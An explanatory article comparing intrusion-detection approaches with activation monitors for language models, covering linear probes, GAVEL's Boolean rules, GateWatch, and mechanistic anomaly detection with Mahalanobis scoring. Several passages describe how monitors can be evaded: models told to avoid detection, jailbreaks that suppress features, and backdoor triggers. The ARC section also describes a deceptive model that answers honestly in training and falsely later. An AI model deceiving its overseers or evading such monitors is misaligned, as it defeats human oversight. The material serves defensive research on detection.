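# Signature rules and anomaly detection for monitoring language model internals

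## Two ways to detect intrusions, and what an activation monitor reads

An activation monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal activity while the model runs, and raises an alert or takes an action when that activity looks wrong. Its builder can define "wrong" in two ways. A signature rule describes bad activity and fires on a match, an approach also called misuse detection in older papers. Anomaly detection records what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it, without describing any attack. Builders of intrusion detection systems, which automatically search for break-ins and misuse on computers and networks, have worked with the same choice for more than forty years.

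### Audit trails and attack strings

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) dates intrusion detection to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. for an unnamed customer. The customer already kept audit trails, records of who ran which job, when, and on which files, mostly for accounting. Anderson proposed using these records to work out a normal range for each user and report the sessions that fell outside it. A masquerader, someone logged in under a stolen name and password, passes the login checks but may work at odd hours or read far more data than the account's owner ever does.

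The simplest profile in the study uses nothing except the hours at which people log on:

score = (A₁ − B₁)² + (A₂ − B₂)² + … + (A₂₄ − B₂₄)²

Here A₁ to A₂₄ are a user's logons in each hour of one day, and B₁ to B₂₄ are the same user's hourly logons on another day about twenty days apart. Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so a security officer who set the cutoff at 40 would investigate two of them. For quantities such as connection time, Anderson's prototype kept a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) over earlier jobs that used the same program and files, and reported any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. The study puts such sessions in the extreme five percent, but on a bell curve they are about one percent, and session lengths need not follow a bell curve.

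The study describes cases where profiles fail. If a user normally logs on at all hours, no logon time can be flagged as unusual. A new user has no history, so the prototype could apply only fixed limits that were the same for everyone.

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned this into a design that did not depend on any particular machine. The design had profiles of how users interact with files and programs, statistical tests on each new audit record, and rules for what to do when a record failed a test. Her premise was that exploiting a system's weakness requires using the system abnormally.

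A signature looks quite different on the page. Roesch (1999), in *Snort*, described a free program of that name, which compares the packets on a small network with a list of one-line rules. One of his examples begins like this:

`alert tcp any any -> 10.1.1.0/24 80`

The rule raises an alert on TCP packets (the kind that carries web traffic) sent from any address and port to port 80, the usual web port, on any machine whose address starts with 10.1.1. The option `content: "/cgi-bin/phf"` requires that string somewhere in the packet, and `msg: "PHF probe!"` sets the label that the operator sees. PHF was a phone-book script that came with early web servers, and a flaw in it let outsiders run commands on them. The rule fires only if a packet meets every condition, and it does not depend on what traffic is usual on this network.

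Rules have since become more elaborate, and two rules for the same attack can differ in quality. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) gives two rules for detecting a leak of phpinfo, a page that lists a web server's configuration. The weaker rule fires when an outsider requests an address containing "/phpinfo.". It misses the leak if someone renames the page, and it also fires when the requested page doesn't exist and nothing has leaked. The better rule inspects the server's reply and fires when the server sends out a page with "phpinfo" in its title, at most once every three minutes per server.

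In 2000, Axelsson described the trade-off between the two approaches in terms that have hardly changed since. Signature detection is meant to detect known attacks quickly and efficiently, but it has trouble with unknown ones and needs frequent updates. Anomaly detection is meant to catch novel attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write into a policy. But it takes up computing resources, and an attacker may gradually train the system to treat his activity as normal.

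Signature rules and anomaly detection were never completely separate. In the founding document of anomaly detection, James P. Anderson Co. also described a signature, in which a program being read or written as if it were data is an almost certain clue of penetration.

### What there is to read inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long in a large model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer.

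A model with 40 layers that produces a list of 5,000 numbers per layer for each token computes 200 million numbers over a conversation of 1,000 tokens. None of them is labeled. An audit record has a field for the logon time, and anyone can read the string "/cgi-bin/phf" in a web request, but nobody can write the equivalent string for "the user wants help with a fraud" by looking at raw activations.

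The usual way round this is a probe: a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept or behaviour from labelled activations. The builder collects conversations that contain the behaviour and conversations that don't, runs the model on all of them, and saves the activations from a chosen layer. A fitting procedure then finds one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant, so that

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

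comes out high for the first group and low for the second. The a's are the activation, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. At run time the monitor computes this sum for each token, combines the results over the conversation (by taking the average or the maximum, say) and raises an alert if the total passes a threshold. Some probes are more complicated, but many are no more than this.

Monitoring activations takes less computation than monitoring the conversation's text. A text monitor is typically a second language model that has to read everything the first one reads and writes. The first model computes its activations anyway, so a probe of the kind above adds only a few thousand multiplications per token. The text may also look harmless when the processing behind it is not. A backdoor, for instance, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only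 when a trigger is present in the input. The trigger may look ordinary to a reader who doesn't know what it is.

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, also offers some direct evidence. It compared activation monitors, including simple probes, with strong text classifiers. The probes were competitive in accuracy, at low false positive rates and in generalisation, and the activation monitors held up better when attackers tried to fool them. Perhaps more usefully, the probes' mistakes were uncorrelated with those of the text classifiers. If each monitor independently missed one attack in ten, both would miss about one in a hundred. An attacker who knows about both monitors will look for attacks that both miss, so the real rate could be higher. The result is still a reason to run a probe alongside a text monitor, and the paper itself recommends layers of defence.

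### Hits, misses and false alarms

Claims like these rest on a few measures, which can all be defined from one table of counts. In this invented example, a monitor scores 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are bad, and raises an alert whenever the score passes a threshold.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

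The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that raise an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is the share of alerts raised by bad cases, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. The base rate is the share of monitored cases that are bad, here 1%.

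The false positive rate in this table is 1%, but 52% of the alerts are false. These two figures are easy to confuse. The person who answers the alerts has to deal with the second, which rises as bad cases get rarer, even if the monitor doesn't change.

The operator chooses the threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. A probe's threshold applies to the weighted sum, and an anomaly detector's applies to some measure of distance from normal. The PHF rule has no score to set a threshold on, since a packet either matches or doesn't, so anyone who wants a different balance has to rewrite the rule.

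Researchers often use AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. Say two bad conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one harmless conversation, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. AUROC takes in every possible threshold, including ones that would produce too many alerts for an operator to handle, so a detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless at an acceptable false positive rate.

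### From rules to models of normal

It helps to order existing language model monitors by how much the builder has to know about the bad case beforehand, because they don't divide neatly into signature rules and anomaly detection.

Hand-written rules are at one end of the range. A person who knows the attack writes out the string that identifies it. Rules over learned detectors are close to this end. In GAVEL, for example, a person still writes the rule, but its terms are named components of behaviour, such as making a threat, that the system detects from activations. Probes trained on examples of the behaviour the operator wants to catch are further along. They require no written rule, but someone must still find and label the examples. Detectors that model only normal behaviour are at the other end. Building one requires only a trusted set, which contains examples on which the language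 model is believed to behave normally. Anderson's means and standard deviations are of this kind, as is much of the work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing.

Although probes and anomaly detectors both come out of machine learning, for most purposes a probe belongs with signatures, because it too learns from known-bad cases. Roesch's instructions for writing a new Snort rule are to run the attack on a test network, record the traffic, find the data unique to the attack and condense it into a rule. Training a probe follows much the same steps, except that a fitting procedure does the analyst's job of finding what distinguishes the bad cases.

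The two also fail in similar ways. Teuwen and colleagues had 60 participants write rules from samples of malicious and harmless traffic, then tested the 3,146 valid rules on unseen samples. Many participants struggled to write rules that generalised to the new samples, and prior experience made surprisingly little difference. Machine learning researchers call this problem overfitting, and it is usually the first thing they check for in a new probe.

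A probe is more flexible than a string match, because a request in unfamiliar words can still produce an activation close to the labelled examples and so score high. Experiments are needed to show how far this flexibility extends. But a probe is not designed to detect behaviour unlike anything in its training examples, just as the PHF rule is not designed to detect a new exploit.

The literature can be misleading on this point, including the most influential paper on the subject, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010). The paper examines why machine learning had achieved so little in working intrusion detection systems. It uses "anomaly detection" to mean machine learning in general, whether or not the system learned from labelled attacks. By Axelsson's definitions, a classifier that learned from attacks is closer to a signature. A reader applying the paper's list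 of problems with anomaly detection to language models therefore needs to check whether each problem comes from learning itself, which would affect probes too, or from having no description of the attack.

### What security teams run

Researchers had been publishing anomaly detectors for more than twenty years, but Sommer and Paxson found almost only signature systems on operational networks. Most of these systems scanned traffic for characteristic strings of bytes.

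Signature-based detection is still in use sixteen years later. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) divides detection methods into signature-based and anomaly-based, with much the same strengths and weaknesses that Axelsson listed. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) counts signature systems among the most widely deployed approaches and attributes this to their transparency, stability and operational maturity. According to Teuwen and colleagues, many security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks) rely on signature systems, and Suricata, a rule-based program with a syntax much like Snort's, is the de facto standard for networks.

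Many security teams now use machine learning alongside rules. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), a poll by a security training institute, 53% of respondents said they used machine learning for threat detection, up from 51% a year earlier. A differently worded question in the same survey put the figure at 45%, up from 39%. But only 16% rated AI and machine learning tools extremely effective at identifying threats in real time, and 13% rated them ineffective, compared with 43% and 3% for endpoint detection, which watches individual machines. The share of respondents who got detection rules from security vendors also rose, from 59% to 73%.

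Two other polls from the same institute provide limited evidence about anomaly detection. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The question covers AI tools of any kind, so the result reveals little about detectors. In a survey of people who write and maintain detections, SANS (2025) found that 67% considered behaviour-based detection the most effective method. Some of that may be anomaly detection, but the term also covers hand-written signatures of known tricks, such as a rule that fires when a word processor starts a command shell.

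So the gap between research on machine learning and its use has narrowed since 2010. It is much harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed for detectors that learn only from normal activity, because none of these surveys separates them from other kinds of machine learning. For example, a team that bought a product containing a classifier trained on malware would give the same answer as a team that profiles its own network.

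## Writing rules over a model's activations

Activations contain no readable strings for a rule to match, so rules over them need another vocabulary. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise 23 named components of behaviour, called cognitive elements, and defines Boolean rules over its outputs. The idea comes from Snort and similar tools, whose users share rules with each other.

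### From example texts to cognitive elements

Seven of the 23 elements are instructions the language model gives the user, such as to click on something or install software. Three are tasks (creating content, building trust and writing database queries), and six are ways of behaving, including making threats and posing as a human. The other seven are topics, such as taxation or personal information. A token can have several elements or none.

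To teach the classifier an element, the builder starts with 300 short texts that show it, all written by GPT-4.1. The set for threats includes sentences like "You will regret this unless you pay me." Rozenfeld and colleagues then ask the monitored model to "think about" making threats while revising the text, and save its activations while it writes the revision. They found that activations saved while the model just read the texts often reflected the element only weakly, and detection was less accurate. Detection was also less accurate when the request to revise didn't name the element.

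Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. GAVEL uses the attention output. It caught 95.5% of misuse on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0% on harmless data. A version trained on feed-forward activations caught 82.3%, with a false positive rate of 20.4%. More than half of the difference in detection comes from one category, racist content, where the feed-forward version caught 31%.

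On Mistral-7B, a small open model with 32 layers, layers 13 to 26 worked best. GAVEL joins the attention outputs of these 14 layers end to end. Each is 4,096 numbers long, so the classifier receives 57,344 numbers per token.

The classifier is a small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It takes five tokens at a time and returns 23 probabilities, one per element. Each training text has a label for only one element, but real conversations mix them. The classifier still handled the mixture. In 54% of the misuse conversations it detected, some tokens carried several elements at once.

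### From elements to an alert

An element counts as present when its probability passes a threshold. GAVEL keeps a presence vector, a list of 23 ones and zeros that records which elements have appeared anywhere in a window of recent tokens. In the experiments the window typically covered the whole conversation. A rule pairs a Boolean formula over this vector with an action. The formula for phishing, in which fake messages trick people into clicking links or giving up information, is

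c₈ ∧ (c₂ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₂₀)

where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. Element c₈ is creating content, c₂ is an instruction to click or enter something, c₆ is an instruction to provide something, and c₂₀ is the topic of personal information. The rule therefore fires if the model creates content and at least one of the other three elements is also present.

In this invented example, a user asks for a text message that appears to come from a parcel company. The presence vector might change as follows.

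| What the model is doing | c₈ create | c₂ click | c₆ provide | c₂₀ personal | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how parcel companies notify customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Drafting an opening about a missed delivery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Adding an instruction to follow a link | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | fires |
| Adding a request for an address and card number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | still true |

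When the rule fires, the operator can have GAVEL stop the model before it finishes the message, replace its output with a prepared text, or steer its activations away from the behaviour. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection, not these actions.

Suppose a charity asks for a newsletter with a link to its sign-up page. The model creates content and writes an instruction to click, so the rule fires again. The classifier is correct, since both elements are present, but the formula describes any message that asks for a click. When the newsletter and the scam have the same presence vector, no formula over these four elements can separate them. The builder would have to add an element, such as deception, to tell them apart.

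GAVEL can also give each rule a score, so that an operator can adjust how sensitive it is, which the PHF rule doesn't allow. For a rule that requires k elements, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Two elements that each score 0.9 give a combined score of 0.9, but scores of 0.9 and 0.01 give only about 0.09. One missing element is enough to make the combined score low, much as one false input makes an AND false.

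### Results on Mistral-7B

The main experiment covers nine kinds of misuse: phishing, SQL injection (malicious database commands), conversations that feed delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda, tax scams, romance scams and online shopping scams. For each kind, a language model wrote 150 misuse conversations, 50 of which are set aside for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The harmless set for racism, for instance, includes questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups.

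GAVEL's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every category. Its detection rate ranged from 86% for tax scams to 100% for romance scams. Its false positive rate was 0.02 for elections and tax scams, or about 10 conversations in 500, and rounded to zero in the other seven categories. Even with no false alarms in 500 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. In the paper's other experiments, the false positive rate was higher for shopping scams (0.04 and 0.14) and racist content (0.02 and 0.09).

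The most informative comparison is with a classifier that also reads Mistral-7B's attention outputs but was trained to recognise the nine misuse categories directly.

| | Classifier per category | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| False positive rate, related harmless conversations (average) | 0.07 | below 0.01 |
| The same, phishing only | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| False positive rate, UltraChat | 0.03 | 0.088 |
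| False positive rate, DialogueSum | 0.00 | 0.008 |

GAVEL raised clearly fewer false alarms than the classifier on harmless conversations that resemble misuse, although phishing alone accounts for more than half of the classifier's average. But GAVEL raised more false alarms than the classifier on each of two public collections of ordinary conversations, UltraChat (chatbot conversations) and DialogueSum (everyday dialogues). Most conversations that a deployed monitor checks would be like these, so 8.8% is probably a better guide to how often it would raise false alarms than the near-zero rates. Even that figure may not hold in deployment, because *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), which tested a different kind of detector, found that a threshold that flagged 8.74% of synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.85% of real ones.

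The 8.8% has at least two possible causes. All nine rules can run on every conversation, and nine independent rules with a false alarm rate of 1% each would together flag 8.6%. UltraChat also contains many requests to write something, and each of those satisfies half of the phishing rule.

The comparison is also limited because the per-category classifier was trained on 9,000 misuse conversations and no harmless ones, whereas a probe normally learns from both. GAVEL had no harmless training data either, so the comparison is a fair test of fine-grained elements against broad categories. But it doesn't show how GAVEL would do against a probe that had also trained on harmless conversations that resemble misuse. Other baselines did train on both harmful and harmless conversations, but they did poorly. Legilimens, which ran on an older model, Llama 2, flagged 70% of the related harmless conversations.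 JBShield flagged only 1% of them but caught just 28% of the misuse.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which read the text of each conversation along with a definition of what to look for. The two did about equally well on undisguised misuse. They then surrounded the harmful material with unrelated harmless text. GPT-4's detection rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the category, while GAVEL's stayed between 86% and 100%. GAVEL's whole-conversation window explains much of this difference, because adding harmless text cannot remove an element that is already present.

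When the model was told that a monitor was watching and that it should avoid detection, GAVEL did at least as well as GPT-4 in eight of nine categories. In the ninth, tax scams, GAVEL caught 71% and GPT-4 caught 91%. In a separate test, the model promoted a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations, with one false alarm in 100, while GPT-4 caught 24% with no false alarms. None of these disguises was designed to obtain the harmful output without setting off its elements, an attack the paper leaves to future work.

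The elements also worked well in other languages. The classifier, trained only on English texts, caught between 86% and 98% of misuse in the four categories tested in Spanish and Mandarin, with false positive rates of at most 0.02. The same texts and rules also worked on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, although smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations. The operator of a new model can reuse the texts and rules but has to collect the model's activations and train a classifier again.

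The paper also describes a tool that uses language models to write the elements and rules from a description. On samples from three existing safety datasets, its rules caught 76% of phishing requests and between 91% and 98% of the other material. These are only true positive rates, so a rule that fired on every conversation would score 100%.

GAVEL needs little extra time or memory to run. On Mistral-7B, it added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model took per token, an increase of less than 1%, and it used about 150 MB of additional graphics memory.

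### How AND, OR and the window change false alarms

Suppose each element is wrongly detected in 5% of harmless conversations, and that errors for different elements are independent. A rule that requires two elements then fires falsely in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. A rule that requires any one of three elements fires falsely in 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The phishing rule requires one element and any one of three others, so its false positive rate is 0.05 × 14.3%, or about 0.7%.

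That figure assumes that the model hasn't created any content, so c₈ appears only by mistake. If the user has asked for a blog post, c₈ is correctly present and the AND gives no protection. The rule then fires whenever any of the other three elements appears by mistake, which happens in 14.3% of such conversations. An AND helps most when harmless conversations rarely contain any of its parts. Creating content is among the most common requests people make of language models, so c₈ is a weak part to rely on.

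Requiring more elements makes a rule miss more cases. If the classifier catches each of two elements 95% of the time, a rule that needs both catches about 90%. Allowing alternatives with OR reduces some of these misses. GAVEL's romance rule has three conditions, but any of eight elements can satisfy one of them and either of two can satisfy another, and it caught every scam. The tax rule requires both threats and taxation, with no alternatives, and it caught the fewest. The pattern doesn't always hold, though, since the elections rule also requires two particular elements and caught 99%.

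The length of the window matters at least as much as the formula. GAVEL's classifier works on segments of five tokens, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens gives it 200 chances to make a mistake. If an element fires falsely in 0.1% of segments, and segments are independent, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the chance that the element fires falsely at least once is 86%. To keep that chance at 1% over 200 segments, the element could fire falsely in only about one of every 20,000 segments.

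A long window also makes AND less effective at preventing false positives. For example, two elements might each fire falsely in 0.1% of segments. If they can fire anywhere in a conversation's 200 segments, both fire falsely in 18% × 18%, or about 3.3%, of conversations. If they have to fire in the same segment, the rate is about 0.02%.

Long windows can also combine unrelated detections that are each correct. For example, a user might ask for a blog post and later for help with a router, and the model might tell them to click on "Settings". The window now contains both content creation and an instruction to click, so the phishing rule fires. None of the nine rules contains a NOT, so no later event can undo the match while the window covers the whole conversation.

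Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring segments share a subject and the recurrent network carries its memory from one token to the next. False firings therefore probably cluster in certain conversations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold however the errors depend on each other. If a monitor has n chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the probability of at least one is between p and n × p. For 200 segments at 0.1% each, the range is 0.1% to 20%. The 18% for independent segments is near the top of that range, so clustering would lower the rate.

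Correlated errors have the opposite effect on AND, where they raise the false alarm rate. One network computes all 23 elements from the same activations, so text that causes a false detection of one element may well cause a false detection of another. If two elements are each falsely detected in 5% of conversations, and always in the same ones, they will wrongly satisfy an AND in 5% of conversations, instead of the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. Arithmetic that assumes independence therefore probably overstates both the harm done by long windows and the benefit of AND. Measuring by how much requires counting false alarms over whole conversations.

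A shorter window could miss a romance scam, which may build trust over many exchanges before any request for money. A better rule might require the elements to come in a certain order, so that it matches a request for money that follows the building of trust but ignores the reverse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which does this for text by treating a conversation as a sequence of events and checking rules about what happened earlier. Rozenfeld and colleagues name better windows as future work.

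### How far a readable rule can be read

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue for explicit rules on three grounds. Classifiers trained on broad misuse data pick up irrelevant patterns, so a hate speech detector also flags harmless talk about ethnic cultures. Each new policy requires a new dataset and another round of training. When a classifier raises an alert, nobody can tell why. With rules, a person can define exactly what counts as a violation, change the definition quickly, share it and check it.

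There is good independent evidence that it matters where the rule is applied. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that take in a written rule and a case and judge whether the case breaks the rule. The detectors had learned what a violation generally looks like and made little use of the rule. The paper's probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 areas of regulation and company policy, and 0.955 with the rule deleted from the text. A guard model designed to follow a supplied policy did little better. It correctly cited the position of the governing clause more than 90% of the time, but replacing that clause with one that allowed the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

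GAVEL can't fail in this way, because ordinary code applies the formula after the classifier has finished. If an operator removes c₂₀ (personal information) from the phishing rule, it no longer affects whether the rule is met.

Explicit rules are also easy to criticise, which is an advantage. The formula for election propaganda requires only that the model creates content and that the topic is electoral politics, so it also covers a neutral article on how to register to vote. A reader can also catch a small slip in the paper's phishing rule, where the plain-English version lists an instruction to grant access but the formula uses a different element, an instruction to provide something. It would be practically impossible to find an equivalent mistake by reading the thousands of weights in a probe.

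The claim about flexibility holds only within the existing vocabulary. The rule for covert medical promotion used elements for healthcare, promotion, deception and role playing, none of which is among the original 23. Adding an element requires example texts for it and retraining the classifier. GAVEL also uses some misuse examples, because the 50 held-out conversations per category helped set its thresholds.

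The larger problem is that the elements are themselves learned. Anyone can understand the tax scam rule, "threats AND taxation", but "threats" here means that the classifier's output for threats passed its threshold. The definition of that element includes warnings about legal and tax consequences, so a conversation about the penalty for filing a tax return late might set off the rule, and a reader couldn't tell that from the rule itself. Each element is effectively a probe, with the weaknesses that probes have. The unreadable part is now inside the elements, divided into smaller pieces that are easier to test one at a time.

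GAVEL's training adds to the doubt because it collects activations while the model is instructed to think about threats, which it usually isn't in use. The classifier could partly learn to recognise a model that is thinking about threats on request. The test results show that it learned more than this, and the results in Spanish and Mandarin make it unlikely that it only matches English words. It could still depend on tone, which survives translation. Detectors can perform well using tone. On Sadhu and colleagues' regulatory cases, a sentiment measure derived from film reviews reached an average AUROC of 0.914. Testing the threat element on angry texts without threats and polite texts with threats would help show how much it depends on tone.

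### Rules over sparse autoencoder features

Another possible vocabulary comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rebuild each activation from a few features in a dictionary of many thousands. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Rozenfeld and colleagues considered this approach but objected that sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and might never learn a feature for the concept a policy needs.

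*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds Boolean rules on such features, using ready-made autoencoders for all 42 layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It turns each feature into three yes-or-no values, which record whether the feature is active at the last token, at any token, and at two or more tokens. For a given task, it ranks these values by how much more often they are "yes" in one class of labelled examples than in the other, and keeps the highest-ranked. It then searches for a formula with at most five logic gates, each of which is AND, OR, or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true).

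In GAVEL, a person chooses the concepts and writes the rule, and training produces the detectors. GateWatch instead gets its concepts from unsupervised training and uses an algorithm to write the rule from around 900 labelled examples. By the ordering in the previous section, GateWatch is therefore a kind of probe, although its decision rule fits on a single line.

Over 24 text classification tasks, the five-gate rules averaged 80.49% accuracy, using an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates each. A probe over all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.66%, and the best probes on raw activations reached 83.84%. The rules had an advantage because they could draw on every layer and token, while the probes saw only the last token at layer 20. When the rules were restricted to the same information, their accuracy fell to 74.02%. They need very little memory, however, and running 1,000 of them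 at once slowed the model by only 2% to 3%.

The Boolean form seems to reduce accuracy very little. Spanioli and David trained more flexible classifiers on the features that the rules had selected, and these reached between 80.39% and 80.61%. The accuracy is lost earlier, when the features are chosen. Once only a few yes-or-no values remain, two examples with opposite labels can look identical, and then no classifier can tell them apart. GAVEL has the same problem with the charity newsletter.

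Performance also depended on the task. The rules beat the full feature probe by 2.57 points on tasks such as detecting spam or clickbait, where the answer depends on which concepts appear in a text. They trailed it by 5.58 points on tasks that depend on how statements relate, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases another. Many harms also depend on relations. For example, a list of concepts can show that a message mentions a bank and a password, but not that the sender is pretending to be the bank.

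The features are harder to understand than GAVEL's elements. One published rule is used to classify whether a sentence answers a question. According to their machine-written descriptions, its five inputs concern technological processes, intellectual property, social activism, crisis terminology and punctuation. It is hard to say what the rule does, even though its logic is explicit. Spanioli and David acknowledge that the descriptions are sometimes vague or wrong, and that they haven't tested whether people understand these rules better than the largest weights of an ordinary probe. They also tested the rules on standard text benchmarks, not in live monitoring for unsafe behaviour.

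*NExT-Guard* (2026) takes safety signals from autoencoder features while the model is generating text, without training on token-level labels. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts a compact set of rules that approximates the decisions of a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Those rules hold only for that version of the model and for data similar to what it was studied on, so an operator who updates the model would have to extract them again.

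Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, may pose a more serious problem for rules of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) examined the features that distinguish a harmful request from the same request inside a jailbreak. Many of them were less active in the jailbreak, which suggests that these attacks often work by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. A rule that requires such a feature to be active would then miss the attack. Adding a NOT would not easily solve this, because the same features are also absent from most harmless conversations.

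## Modelling normal activations and scoring deviations

All the rules covered so far require a description of what to look for. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano proposed a monitor that doesn't need one. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The monitor would learn how a model normally arrives at a certain kind of output and flag any output that the model arrived at in some other way.

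### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In every training example where the diamond appears on camera, it appears because it is there. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable object, but this time it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector that could check whether the normal explanation still applied would flag the heist, even if nobody had thought of fakes beforehand.

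Looking for unusual activations differs from looking for unusual inputs. As ARC points out, a model might process a strange input in the ordinary way, or an innocuous input in a strange way. A backdoor can cause strange processing of an innocuous input, since its trigger may look like normal text. ARC suggested backdoors as a test problem because whoever plants one knows which outputs it causes. It also listed subtler cases, such as a story in which a character screams. The model may write the scream because it represents the character as scared or as excited.

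ARC hoped the method might even expose a deceptive model, one that gives honest answers in training because honesty serves its aims there, and false answers later when they serve those aims better.

The proposal requires a formal definition of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, which ARC didn't have. Most experiments since then have instead tested whether activations are far from their usual values, which is easier. But activations depend on the input as well as on what the model does with it, so this test is still partly a search for unusual inputs, which ARC wanted to avoid.

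### From a trusted set to a threshold

The builder chooses a trusted set of examples, runs the model on it, records the activations at one or more layers, and fits a description of them, such as their average and spread. For each new case, the monitor scores the activation against that description and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also starts from a trusted set, but checks whether the trusted examples explain an output.

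The builder has no bad cases for setting the threshold, but can use trusted examples held back from fitting. If 10 out of 1,000 held-back examples score above 70, a threshold of 70 gives a false positive rate of about 1%. That estimate applies only to cases that resemble the trusted set, and it does not measure how many attacks the monitor would catch.

### Distance, density and unseen features

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

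d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new activation and μ is the mean of the trusted activations. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in an activation varies across the trusted set and how the numbers vary together. The formula extends Anderson's count of standard deviations from one number to many.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. Both average zero, their variances are 4 and 0.25, and they vary independently. The formula becomes

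d = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25)

The point (3, 0) scores √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 2) scores √(4/0.25) = 4. The second point is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but it scores higher because trusted activations hardly vary in that direction. If both numbers follow bell curves, about a third of normal cases score 1.5 or more, and only about one in 3,000 scores 4 or more.

The distance can also detect unusual combinations. Suppose instead that both variances are 1 and the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Then (1, 1) scores about 1.0, while (1, −1) scores about 4.5. In both cases, each number is just one standard deviation from its average, so checking each number separately would flag neither point.

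Real activations have thousands of numbers, which makes Σ hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted examples than numbers, Σ has no inverse, so the formula doesn't work as written. The builder can then drop the directions in which the trusted activations don't vary, or add a small constant to every variance.

The number of directions also makes a narrow change hard to detect. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations in every direction. With 4,096 directions and normally distributed variation, normal cases have squared distances of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An attack that moves the activation five standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25. The distance would barely change, although a probe trained on that direction would detect the attack easily.

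Some jailbreaks may be narrow in this way. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that the average size of the activations was broadly similar for jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The differences were consistent but localised, and the paper describes them as subtle changes to otherwise normal processing.

A single average and covariance matrix can also describe the trusted set badly. Suppose half the set is arithmetic and half is poetry, and one of the numbers in the activation is close to −5 for arithmetic and 5 for poetry. The average is 0, so a new case at 0 looks perfectly normal on that number, although no trusted example is near it.

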